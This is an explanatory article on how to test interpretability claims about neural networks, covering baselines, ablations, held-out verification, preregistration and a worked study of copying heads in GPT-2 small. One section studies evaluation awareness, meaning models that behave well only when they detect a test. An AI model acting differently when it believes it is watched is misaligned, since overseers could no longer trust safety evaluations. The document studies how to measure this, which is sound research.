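# Testing interpretability claims with hypotheses, baselines, interventions and verification

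## What an interpretability claim is and how it is tested

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers design the training procedure that sets the weights, but they do not write the rules that the trained network follows, and they almost never know what those rules are. Interpretability researchers try to find out by examining the numbers the network computes between its input and its output.

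An interpretability claim is a statement about what a model represents or computes internally, or about why it behaves as it does. Examples are "this layer contains information about whether a film review is favourable" and "the model completes this phrase by copying from an earlier sentence". Such claims are hard to check because much of the usual evidence would look the same if they were false. Suppose one unit in a network responds strongly to French text. The network may use the unit to write French, but we could see the same response if the network ignored the unit, or if the unit responded to accented letters in any language.

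*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. Under this definition, an explanation must enable someone to predict or change what the model does, no matter how satisfying it sounds, and an experiment can test whether it does.

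### From text to activations

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Most current models are transformers, which work in layers. The model first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in the text. The embedding is the starting content of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds to it. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights turns the stream at the final position into a score for each possible next token.

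Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions: for each token, a head computes how much weight to give to the tokens before it and copies over a weighted mix of what it finds there. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) work on one position at a time and transform what the stream already holds, which often includes retrieving a stored fact. Leaving aside some rescaling, the content of the stream is a plain sum:

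stream at layer L = embedding + all attention outputs up to L + all MLP outputs up to L

Activations are the numbers a model computes at a given layer and position. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Much of interpretability relies on treating an activation as a sum, because a researcher can then remove or replace one term and let the rest of the computation run.

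*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, illustrates how attention heads work together with the sequence A B C A B, which a model should continue with C. In a small transformer with two layers of attention and no MLPs, two heads can produce this continuation. A head in the first layer writes information about the previous token to each position, so the position of C contains information about B. At the second B, a head in the second layer attends to the position that contains this information and raises the score of C as the next token. Researchers call this second head an induction head.

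### What researchers look for inside

A single neuron, one number in a layer's list, is a poor unit to study because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with single attention heads. Much work therefore looks for features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across the whole list of numbers, that researchers claim stands for a concept. The further an activation points along that direction, the more strongly the concept is supposed to be present.

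Researchers who already have a concept in mind can use labelled examples to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as sentiment from the model's activations. This tests whether the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

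Researchers who do not know in advance what to look for often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In its standard form, training penalises the gap between the original activation and the approximation, and also the total size of the coefficients, which keeps most of them at zero. Neither penalty measures whether a direction means anything. After training, a person or another language model looks at the texts on which a direction is most active and writes a label for it, such as "legal language". The label is a hypothesis, even if it seems to fit those texts well.

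A larger-scale claim is that a specific subset of the model's components and connections, called a circuit, carries out some behaviour. For example, the two heads that complete A B C A B with C form a circuit.

### Four steps, repeated

Testing a claim of any of these types comes down to four steps, each with its own question.

1. State a claim. What should be true of the model, and what result would count against it?
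2. Choose what to compare it with. Would the same evidence turn up if the claim were false, and could a cheaper method do as well?
3. Intervene. Does the behaviour change in the predicted way when the researcher changes the part that the claim names?
4. Verify on new data. Does the result hold on inputs that played no role in finding it?

For example, a researcher might claim that a particular head is an induction head after seeing a picture of attention weights in which it attends to the right place in a handful of sentences. She can score every other head in the model, and the heads of an untrained copy, on the same pattern. If many of them score about as high, the picture is not evidence for the claim. She can then ablate the head, replacing its contribution with a reference value, and measure how much worse the model gets at completing repeated sequences. Barez and colleagues recommend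 comparing that damage with the damage from ablating random components of matched size, since removing almost any component hurts performance a little. They also recommend measuring other behaviours, because a head whose removal damages all of them is important but not specifically an induction head. Finally, she can test on fresh sequences of random tokens, where the model cannot rely on memorised phrases.

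The evidence for induction heads in small attention-only models has held up well. Ablating the heads damages the behaviour, and the heads appear abruptly during training, at the same time as the model gets sharply better at using its context. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models with MLPs, so a careful claim has to specify the kind of model it covers.

Researchers usually repeat these steps. Sharkey and colleagues describe the work as breaking a network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses. When a test fails, the researcher has to improve either the hypothesis or the way she divided up the network. Data that shaped the revised claim can't test it independently, so each round of testing needs its own held-out set, meaning data put aside before the analysis began.

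In the protocol that Barez and colleagues propose, researchers define the behaviour and the criteria for success, then fix the baselines, and only then apply the interpretability method. This order matters because researchers who choose baselines after seeing the result can choose ones that make the result look better.

### Three things called a baseline

Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the field's persistent problems. Some of the confusion comes from the word "baseline", which their survey uses in three senses: a probe's score on randomly labelled data, rival methods that a new method should beat, and a model's performance after an experimenter has overwritten some of its activations. These serve different purposes, so one cannot substitute for another.

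A null baseline is the same analysis run on something known to lack the claimed structure, such as a model with random weights or a dataset with shuffled labels. It is like dipping a pregnancy test in tap water. If a line appears, then a line on the real sample is not evidence of pregnancy. Without a null baseline, a researcher risks a false discovery, which means reporting a result as a fact about the model when the method would have produced it even without the claimed structure.

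A simple-method baseline tests a simpler method on the same task. For example, a weather service that is right about rain on 80 days in 100 is only slightly better than predicting "the same as yesterday" if that is right on 78. For a language model, the simpler method might be a linear probe or a prompt that asks the model directly. Without this comparison, an elaborate method may get credit it doesn't deserve. Even if the structure it finds is real, the method may add nothing because the task was easy.

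The third sense, the reference value, is what replaces an input or activation when a researcher removes its contribution. Every ablation uses one, such as zero, an average or a value from another input, and the choice can change the measured effect. Researchers sometimes don't report which value they used or check that the result holds with a different one. They may then mistake damage caused by the replacement for an effect of the component's absence.

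The effect on reported numbers can be large. A common score for SAEs asks how much of a model's performance survives when the SAE's reconstruction stands in for the real activation:

share recovered = (loss with reconstruction − loss with ablation) / (original loss − loss with ablation)

Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better. Suppose, with invented figures, that the original loss is 2.0 and that replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 2.4. If replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss to 10, the SAE recovers 95 per cent. If replacing it with its average raises the loss to only 4, the same SAE recovers 80 per cent.

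### The dead salmon

The best-known demonstration of a convincing result where there was nothing to find is a neuroscience paper, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009). Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen across thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels, and the usual analysis runs a separate statistical test on each one. Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to determine what emotion each person was feeling. They looked for voxels whose signal differed between the photographs and the rest periods, with a threshold of p < 0.001 and a minimum group of three voxels. Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels passed, and several of them formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

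Noise alone should cross a threshold of 0.001 about once in a thousand tests, so 8,064 tests should give about eight false positives. The signals in neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together, partly because the analysis smooths the image, so false positives form clusters that look like anatomy. The researchers repeated the analysis with two standard corrections for the number of tests. One limits the chance of any false positive in the whole search, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results. No voxel remained significant under either correction, even when the researchers relaxed the limit to 25 per cent.

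Many fMRI studies published at the time did not correct for multiple tests. In the journal version of their paper, published later under the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues counted 193 of 260 fMRI studies in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* that made the correction, so about a quarter did not. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 researchers had made it.

Even a small search can produce false positives. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers, gives the example of an experiment with three factors, which has seven main and interaction effects to test. If none of these effects is real, there is still a 30 per cent chance that at least one looks significant. Interpretability searches are usually far bigger. A researcher who checks 30,000 SAE features for a link with some property, at the salmon study's threshold, should expect about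 thirty hits by chance alone.

Once the salmon study corrected for the number of tests, its fMRI analysis correctly found no brain activity. People often misread the study as proof that fMRI is unreliable. *Go Figure*, a paper on how neuroimaging results appear in print, traces this mistake to the salmon article's only figure, which shows the brain before correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a 2025 position paper, applies the study's lesson to neural networks, where correcting for the number of tests solves only part of the problem.

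Bennett and colleagues also distinguish their problem from a second one, which their corrections do not solve. If a researcher selects voxels because they correlate strongly with a task and then reports the strength of that correlation from the same data, the reported correlation will be too high, because the selection favoured voxels whose correlation was raised by noise. Scores are inflated in the same way when someone picks the ten best features on a set of prompts and reports their scores on those prompts. The remedy is the fourth step, measuring the selected voxels or features on a held-out set.

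### Kinds of evidence

Running a method on a source that contains no structure can reveal that the method finds structure everywhere. A method that passes this test may still be wrong about a particular model, so researchers use several kinds of evidence to check. They compare a result with null baselines and simple methods to see whether it stands out. They intervene on the part of the model in question to see whether the model's behaviour depends on it. In known-answer tests, they plant a mechanism in a model and see whether a method recovers it. In case investigations, they apply the methods to deployed models and real questions, where there is usually no answer key and they have to judge a finding by whether its predictions come true. In replication, other people, and lately AI agents, redo the work to see whether they get the same result.

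## Writing a claim that can turn out false

No experiment can count against a claim that makes no specific prediction, such as "The model knows it is being tested." Researchers care about this property, called evaluation awareness, because safety tests become misleading if a model behaves well only when it detects a test. But almost any result fits the claim as worded, because mentioning a test would count as evidence that the model knows, while a model that doesn't mention one might still know.

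*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a claim falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could in principle prove it wrong. A falsifiable claim about a model's internals names a behaviour, the inputs on which it should occur, the part of the model responsible, the effect of changing that part, and a result that would refute the claim.

### Rewriting a vague claim

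The claim should first name a behaviour, since nobody can count instances of "knowing". Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, had a second language model rate each response from 0 to 3 for how much awareness of a test it showed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) counts a marker in the output of a model organism, which is a model that researchers give the trait they want to study. The marker almost disappeared when the researchers added a line to the prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation. A line about deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under test. Since "tested" and "deployed" are not opposites, the claim has to specify which conditions it compares. A first rewrite of the claim is "The model says it is in a test more often on test prompts than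 on other prompts."

The claim also needs to specify which prompts it covers. Benchmark questions and real users' chats differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a linear probe to separate the two, using activations from the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probe labelled 98.8 per cent of the benchmark questions as evaluation and none of the chats. Devbunova then had another model rewrite users' requests in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions, and the probe labelled 94.5 per cent of these as evaluation too. It labelled none of the opening lines from a dialogue benchmark that way. The probe had learned to detect benchmark format, so the second rewrite adds "on prompts whose format and purpose vary independently."

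Format is a rival hypothesis here, a different explanation that predicts the same result. Lee and colleagues give another example, in which every doctor in some translation data is male, every male is a doctor, and a neuron makes the model choose masculine forms in Spanish. If the neuron responds to "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, which may be a bias. If it responds to "male", there is no bias. That data can't distinguish the two explanations, but a sentence about a male nurse could.

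The remaining parts are the internal object, the predicted effect and the refuting result. With these added, the claim might read: "On prompts whose format and purpose vary independently, pushing the layer-24 activation at the last token towards the evaluation side of the probe's direction raises the share of responses that mention a test by at least 10 percentage points in both formats. Pushing it the same distance in random directions raises that share by less than 2 points." These figures are invented, but a real claim needs figures like them. A rise of 4 points would refute this claim, and so would a large rise that appeared only in benchmark format. The claim no longer says that the model knows it is being tested, which would need a separate argument.

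### The ladder of claims

The rewritten claim is about what happens when someone changes the model. Researchers can make weaker or stronger claims about the same direction, and each claim needs its own evidence.

| Rung | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Activations lie further along the direction, on average, for test prompts | A difference that survives correction for the number of directions searched |
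| Decodability | A probe can tell test prompts from others | Accuracy on held-out prompts well above a null baseline, with properties such as format varied separately |
| Intervention effect | Pushing activations along the direction makes the model mention tests more often | An actual change to the activations and a measured change in behaviour |
| Specific causal contribution | This direction produces the change, a random one does not, and other behaviour stays the same | Matched controls and measurements of other behaviours |
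| Mechanistic role | Earlier layers write the result of detecting test cues to this direction, and later layers use it to choose words | Successful predictions about what feeds the direction and what reads it, on cases where rival accounts disagree |

A correlation does not guarantee decodability, because two groups of prompts can differ on average and still overlap too much for any probe to sort individual prompts. Decodability does not guarantee an intervention effect, because a probe can read information that the model never uses. Similarly, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that when researchers label an SAE feature by the standard method of inspecting its most activating texts, the label can be wrong about what the feature does when they steer with it.

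Heidari and colleagues' study shows that these rungs can be only loosely connected. In all six models tested, a probe on at least one layer separated test prompts from chats with an AUROC above 0.7. (AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random chat; 0.5 is guessing.) The prompts came from benchmarks and user chats, so format could explain part of the separation. The probe's score on a prompt was barely related to whether the model talked about a test in its response, with correlations below 0.19. However, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses scored zero for awareness, so there was little variation to correlate with the probe's score. Steering along the probe's direction raised the average awareness score by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on the three-point scale, depending on the model. This supports the claim that the direction can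 raise awareness scores, but doesn't establish that it does so without steering.

An intervention's effect may also come from disturbing the model rather than from the particular direction. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) tested for this in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, a study of sign errors, in which a model writes a plus for a minus (or the reverse) partway through a long calculation but does everything else correctly. They subtracted one direction from the residual stream at the point where the model writes the sign. In calculus problems on Llama-3.3-70B, this flipped 13 of 14 held-out errors in which the model had wrongly written a minus. Matched random directions and edits at control layers had no such effect. The edit also broke correct answers that contained a minus, but none of 72 correct answers that contained a plus. On this evidence, the direction contributes specifically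 to writing a minus sign, whether or not the minus is a mistake. The edit was less specific on Mistral-Small, where it damaged correct answers of every kind.

Showing that a component makes a specific contribution doesn't establish what it computes. Agarwal and colleagues found that a late layer in Llama supports whichever sign the model is already writing, while certain late layers in Qwen-2.5-72B push toward a minus whichever sign the model is writing. These roles look the same when the model writes a minus, so testing a claim about them requires problems where it writes a plus. Knowing where the sign is determined also did not tell the researchers whether they could change it. In Phi-4, the sign is determined at a similarly late depth, but the same edit changed almost none of the model's errors. The researchers attribute this to about fifteen layers writing the sign redundantly.

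This ladder refines Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactuals, described in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Answering a question at one level of the hierarchy requires information from that level or a higher one. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the hierarchy to refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. It is an association if activations predict refusal, and an intervention effect if replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, for example that a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful prompt that it actually answered.

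Interpretability researchers have an advantage over doctors because they can run the same model on the same prompt with and without an edit, while a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. A claim is harder to test this way when it describes the edit by its meaning. For example, "if the model had not taken this for a test" does not specify which numbers in the model to change.

### What exactly a probe estimates

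*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a way to spell out what evidence a claim rests on. It treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network that should answer certain questions about it correctly. Researchers make three choices: which queries the explanation must answer and how often each comes up, which explanations are admissible, and how to measure error. The score of an explanation e is then

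L(e) = average over queries q of D(true answer to q, answer given by e)

where D is the error measure. The best explanation is the admissible one with the lowest score.

For Devbunova's probe, each query is the question of whether a prompt with a given activation is an evaluation or an ordinary request. The admissible explanations are linear classifiers that take the last token's activation at layer 24 as input, and the error is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Devbunova trained a second probe on all four kinds of prompt: benchmark questions, dialogue-benchmark lines, chats, and chats rewritten in benchmark format. The scores below are averages of the published error rates.

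| Queries | Probe trained on benchmark questions and chats | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chats | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds, equally weighted | 48.9% | 2.2% |

The two probes perform almost equally well on the original queries, although only one of them has learned format. On the wider set, that probe performs at about chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways for an interpretability result to fail, and the probe can illustrate all of them.

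- **Estimation error.** The result depends on the particular sample, random seed or settings, or on an uncorrected search through many candidates. A probe trained on another thousand prompts might find a different direction.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best admissible explanation fits badly. If every linear probe failed, the model might still hold the information in a form that no linear probe can read.
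- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as the two probes almost do in the table's first row.
- **Mismatch between the measurement and the claim.** The researcher measures one quantity and makes a claim about another. An example would be citing the probe's low error rate as evidence that the model acts on the difference.

More data reduces estimation error, but it can't distinguish between explanations that agree on every query. Doing so requires different queries or a narrower set of admissible explanations. If at least one explanation answers every query perfectly, adding queries can only reduce the number that do. Later sections cover proofs and experiments on non-identifiability, and tests on random networks, which help expose mismatched claims.

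Devbunova's wider set of prompts does not rule out every rival explanation either. All the prompts labelled as evaluation came from benchmark datasets, and all the ordinary ones came from a single collection of user chats, so the second probe could have learned differences in topic between those sources. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the datasets are stand-ins, and claims only that the usual training setup fails to isolate awareness of a test, not that models lack this awareness.

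### Disclosing the assumptions behind a causal claim

Causal experiments also depend on identification assumptions, which the measurements themselves don't test. For example, activation patching supports a claim about a pathway only if the copied activation doesn't switch on another pathway that is normally inactive. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers who use causal language should list these assumptions, as economists commonly do. They want abstracts to state whether a claim is causal and, if so, which strategy supports it. They also want the paper to justify each assumption, offer a test or at least describe a finding that would count against it, and explain what happens to the conclusion if the assumption fails.

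Their May 2026 position paper includes an audit of ten well-known interpretability papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them in part. Seven neither tested an assumption nor analyzed what would follow if it failed. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two, and three more did so partly. The other two, both critiques of the methods, clearly distinguished the score from the claim.

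Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, and only one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. They also had two people code 30 papers using only abstracts and publication details. Neither coder found a dedicated section on assumptions, but an abstract is a poor place to look for one. The coders often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They found that 19 or 26 papers substituted a score for an argument, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. The case for disclosure rests mostly on the logic of causal claims, and the audit adds some examples.

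Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the quantity they are estimating, the kind of intervention that defines it, and the explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish. Readers can then see whether two papers about "the mechanism" study the same thing, and under what conditions a result should carry over to new inputs. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that the wording of about half could suggest more than the method supported. To get this figure, they had to assign verbs such as "encodes" to levels of Pearl's hierarchy, and they accept that some authors use such verbs by convention. They therefore present the result as a problem with the field's vocabulary, not as a count of unreliable findings.

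One objection is that interpretability is engineering, so if a steering vector reliably reduces harmful answers, its user need not care whether it is the true cause. Lin and Liu reply that their rule applies only to papers that make causal claims, and that other researchers can just describe what they built. Joshi and colleagues respond to the related view that researchers should judge methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. They argue that such success is informative only if it depends on something that also holds outside the task, and they cite SAE probes that fail when the inputs change. Their reply is strongest for safety tools, which have to work on untested inputs, and much weaker for tools that will be used on the same kind of data they were tested on.

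### Exploration and confirmation

Researchers need to notice something before they can make a precise claim about it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has supervised more than twenty papers, divides research into ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. After choosing a problem, researchers explore it by running many quick experiments and following up whatever looks odd. They aim to gain information and may not have a hypothesis yet. Understanding begins when they can write down a hypothesis and describe evidence for and against it. In distillation, they turn the results into a few claims with enough evidence to persuade a sceptic. Researchers often go back a stage when an experiment turns out not to make sense.

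Nanda thinks beginners often get stuck because they expect to have a clear hypothesis while they are still exploring. On this view, demanding thresholds and controls at the start would slow people down when they most need to try things. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly exempts work that generates hypotheses from its framework. This exemption seems right, provided that researchers present what they find as a hypothesis and then test it on a held-out set.

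Confirmation needs stricter rules. Researchers should write down the rival hypotheses and find an experiment for which those hypotheses predict different results. Before seeing the results, they should also decide how large an effect would count as meaningful, because almost any non-zero effect can seem meaningful afterwards. Preregistration makes these decisions checkable by recording the predictions, the analysis and the criteria for success before the researchers collect or examine the data that will test them.

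Several interpretability studies from 2026 fixed their criteria before testing. Agarwal and colleagues used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the direction and the pass marks for their study of sign errors, then saved these choices in version control before scoring 2,253 new cases. Of the 29 preregistered checks, 23 passed, and the researchers reported the six failures. Because the criteria were already fixed, they could not redefine success after seeing that the edit had little effect on Phi-4.

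*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a model retains during training, sorts its predictions into passed, failed and unscoreable. A prediction is unscoreable if its measurement or intervention failed its own validity check, so a broken experiment counts as neither a success nor a failure. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of automated explanation scoring, the researchers wrote down three possible outcomes before extending a pilot from 40 neurons to 400. They also listed the analyses they had not preregistered, so readers can tell which findings are still exploratory. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares representations across models, lists every preregistered prediction with its outcome. When a clear trend misses its threshold, the paper reports both the failed test and the size of the trend.

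The value of a preregistration depends partly on who holds the record. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), which studies groups of language models rather than their internals, describes its records as local files with timestamps and hashes, not entries in an outside registry. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. It can show that a prediction has stayed the same since someone recorded the hash, but readers have to trust the researchers about when that was unless an outside registry supplies an independent date.

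Even an accurate registration date can't rule out private trial runs, which are easy to do on a language model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers who experiment on language models register the study now and confirm it on a model that does not yet exist. They must specify in advance which future model will qualify and how many invalid outputs would disqualify it. For interpretability, they would also need access to the new model's activations and a claim that can be applied to different models. A claim about "layer 24" may have no meaning in the next model, but one about "the last quarter of the layers", the form that Agarwal and colleagues used to compare their models, could still be tested.

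## One claim tested from start to finish

A 2026 preprint by Juli Huang applies all four steps to the claim that a few attention heads in GPT-2 small are causally responsible for copying a repeated sequence of words. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a researcher can remove each of the 144 heads in turn and measure the effect. Only part of the claim passed its tests. Huang also ran a faulty version of the experiment that looks reasonable at first.

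### The task and the score

In the copying task, the model sees a sequence of words that starts to repeat and has to supply the next word. Huang generated 200 prompts, using half for discovery and holding out the rest.

The score for a head is the log-probability that the correct word loses when the head is gone:

effect of head h = average over prompts of [log p(correct word, intact model) − log p(correct word, model without h)]

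Natural logarithms give log probabilities in nats. A drop of one nat divides the probability by e, about 2.72. Probabilities that fall by the same factor lose the same number of nats, so a fall from 60 to 30 per cent is a loss of 0.69 nats, as is a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 per cent.

### Removing one head and nothing else

Huang removed a head by replacing its output with zeros, which is easy to do in the wrong place. In GPT-2 small, each head produces 64 numbers per token. The layer lines up the 12 heads' outputs in a row of 768 numbers, multiplies the row by a table of weights called the output projection, and adds the result to the residual stream. Leaving aside a constant, the layer adds

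h₁W₁ + h₂W₂ + … + h₁₂W₁₂

where h₁ is the output of head 1 and W₁ is the part of the projection that handles it. Before the projection, the first 64 numbers belong to head 1 alone. Setting them to zero removes h₁W₁ and leaves the other eleven terms as they were. After the projection there are still 768 numbers, but each one mixes all 12 heads. Zeroing the first 64 at that point deletes a little of every head's contribution and leaves most of head 1's in place.

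Both versions run without an error and rank the heads. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their top fives shared no heads. Two unrelated rankings would also have no overlap in their top fives about 84 per cent of the time, so the faulty ranking was close to useless as a guide to the correct one.

A held-out set would probably not catch this mistake, because wiping the same 64 numbers should do similar damage on new prompts. A better check is to compare the change in the layer's output with the head's own term, such as h₁W₁, which it should match. Other recent studies edit in the right place. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), which studies a transformer for tables of data, patches heads before the projection, and *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) zeroes the projection's input.

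### Choosing on one half, testing on the other

Huang ranked the heads on the discovery prompts, took the top five, and measured their effect on the held-out prompts. Selecting and testing on the same data can severely inflate results. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for psychiatric imaging, demonstrates this with two classes of 80 samples each and 20,000 features of pure noise per sample, so nothing in the data can separate the classes. A classifier reached 91 per cent accuracy on its test samples when the researchers used all the samples to select features, but only 45 to 56 per cent when they used the training samples alone.

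In Huang's study the split mattered much less. The ranking of heads was almost the same on both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974, so noise in the choice of prompts had little influence on which heads came top. The held-out half was needed to find this out, but comparing the halves doesn't test whether the result extends to other kinds of copying, because the same program generated both.

### Comparing the five heads with random ones

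On the held-out prompts, the effect of the five heads was 0.412 nats. A loss of that size multiplies a probability by 0.66, reducing 60 per cent to about 40. To test whether other heads had the same effect, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of heads and another 1,000 sets matched by layer. The layer-matched sets control for the possibility that any heads in certain layers matter more. The effect was 0.029 nats for the random sets and 0.051 for the layer-matched ones.

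None of the control sets reached 0.412 nats, which gives a p-value of 0.001 by the following argument. Suppose the five heads were really no different from a random set. Their score and the 1,000 control scores would then be 1,001 draws from the same pool, and the five heads would be equally likely to take any rank from first to last. If k of the B control scores are at least as high, the five heads rank in place k + 1. The chance of ranking that high or higher is

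p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

With k = 0 and B = 1,000, p is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. This is the smallest value that 1,000 draws can give.

The extra 1 counts the observed score as one of the draws, which keeps the p-value above zero, as *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) explains. Without it, the p-value here would be k/B, which is zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives the example of a search through 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles per gene. If there are no real differences, about 30 genes will still have a p-value of exactly zero. Correcting for multiple tests can't remove them, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. A search through SAE features would have the same problem.

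The p-value is a poor measure of effect size because the number of draws limits how small it can be. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) froze a group of 30 heads in GPT-2 small at their average outputs. This removed 94.7 per cent of the model's ability to copy random tokens, while freezing five matched random groups removed a median of 1.9 per cent. With five draws, the p-value can't go below 1/6, even though the difference is clear.

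Beating random heads is also a fairly weak test. If some heads consistently matter more than others, the five that matter most on the discovery prompts will beat most random sets on new prompts, even if they matter just as much for every other task.

### Copying, or everything?

To test whether the chosen heads were specific to copying, Huang also measured the damage to arithmetic. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* warns against concluding that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not. The right test compares the effects directly. Huang compared the damage to the two tasks for the chosen heads and for the random sets, and got p = 0.078. By the formula above, about 77 of the 1,000 random sets were at least as specific to copying as the chosen five.

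Huang then reran the study once with 500 prompts per task, after committing to report the result whatever it was. The effect on copying held up, but the p-value for specificity rose to 0.274, even though more prompts should have made a clear difference easier to detect. This doesn't prove that the heads serve both tasks equally, since an insensitive test can also give a non-significant result.

The choice of score matters a lot for this comparison because accuracy only measures whether the correct word ranks first, and GPT-2 small gets none of the arithmetic problems right. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so an edit that makes the right answer much less likely leaves the score unchanged (a floor effect). DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 that Huang also tested, scores zero on arithmetic too. Its average log-probability for the correct answer is −7.38 nats, equivalent to a probability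 of about 0.06 per cent. Halving that probability would lower the log-probability by 0.69 nats but leave accuracy at zero.

At the other end, a ceiling effect can hide damage from accuracy scores. GPT-2 small gets nearly all the copying prompts right, and if the probability of the correct word falls from 90 to 60 per cent, that word still ranks first. Log-probability shows the loss in both cases.

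Even with a better score, arithmetic is a weak comparison task if the model can't do it, because removing heads can't damage an ability the model lacks. Ordinary text is more informative. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removing four selected heads cut accuracy on the target task from 84.3 to 15.1 per cent, while removing four control heads left it at 84.7. Loss on ordinary text rose by similar amounts, 0.117 for the selected heads and 0.096 for the controls. Because the general damage was similar, the large difference in target accuracy is good evidence that the selected heads matter specifically for that task.

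### The same protocol on a second model

Huang repeated the procedure unchanged on DistilGPT2, which has 6 layers and 72 heads. The results of the faulty ablation were again unrelated to those of the correct one, with a correlation of 0.001 and no overlap in the top five.

| Held-out result on DistilGPT2 | Chosen five heads | Random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on copying (nats) | 0.586 | 0.080 |
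| Specificity to copying | 0.492 | 0.023 |

The layer-matched sets had an effect of 0.054 nats. Specificity also held this time, with p = 0.001 for that comparison and for both comparisons of the effect on copying. Copying accuracy was 90 per cent, so the ceiling was less of a problem than in GPT-2 small.

Three of the five heads are in the model's first layer, where they can't use the output of an earlier head, so they can't be induction heads in the usual sense. They may supply something that later heads depend on. Huang treats the replication as a second test of the protocol and doesn't claim that the two models share a circuit.

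### If Huang had skipped a check

Each omission would have led to a different conclusion about GPT-2 small, and most of these conclusions would have looked publishable.

| Check left out | What the remaining evidence would have suggested |
|---|---|
| Zeroing before the output projection | Five heads drive copying, with all five correct heads missing from the list |
| Held-out prompts | The same five heads, with an effect that selection might explain |
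| Random and layer-matched sets | A loss of 0.412 nats, with no way to tell whether any five heads would cause it |
| Scoring by log-probability | Arithmetic accuracy stays the same, so the heads must be specific to copying |
| The arithmetic task | These are the model's copying heads |
| The larger rerun | The heads are "marginally" specific to copying, at p = 0.078 |

The accuracy error is especially misleading because it turns the model's inability to do arithmetic into apparent evidence of specificity.

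### How much of the claim survives

The GPT-2 small result reaches the intervention-effect rung on the ladder of claims. Removing the five heads hurts copying, and hurts it more than removing matched heads does. The evidence of specificity is too weak for the next rung, a specific causal contribution. The DistilGPT2 result reaches that rung provisionally, because it relies on one comparison task that the model can't do. Neither result shows what the heads compute.

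The word "responsible" in the original claim is also too strong. Wang identified five induction heads in GPT-2 small by their behaviour, and none of them is among Huang's five. The two studies used different copying tasks and reference values, so their results don't contradict each other, but it is hard to call either set *the* copying heads. Freezing Wang's five removed 60.8 per cent of the copying ability, much less than the 94.7 per cent removed by freezing the group of 30 that contains them. When Wang froze the other 25 heads one at a time, most of them made almost no difference.

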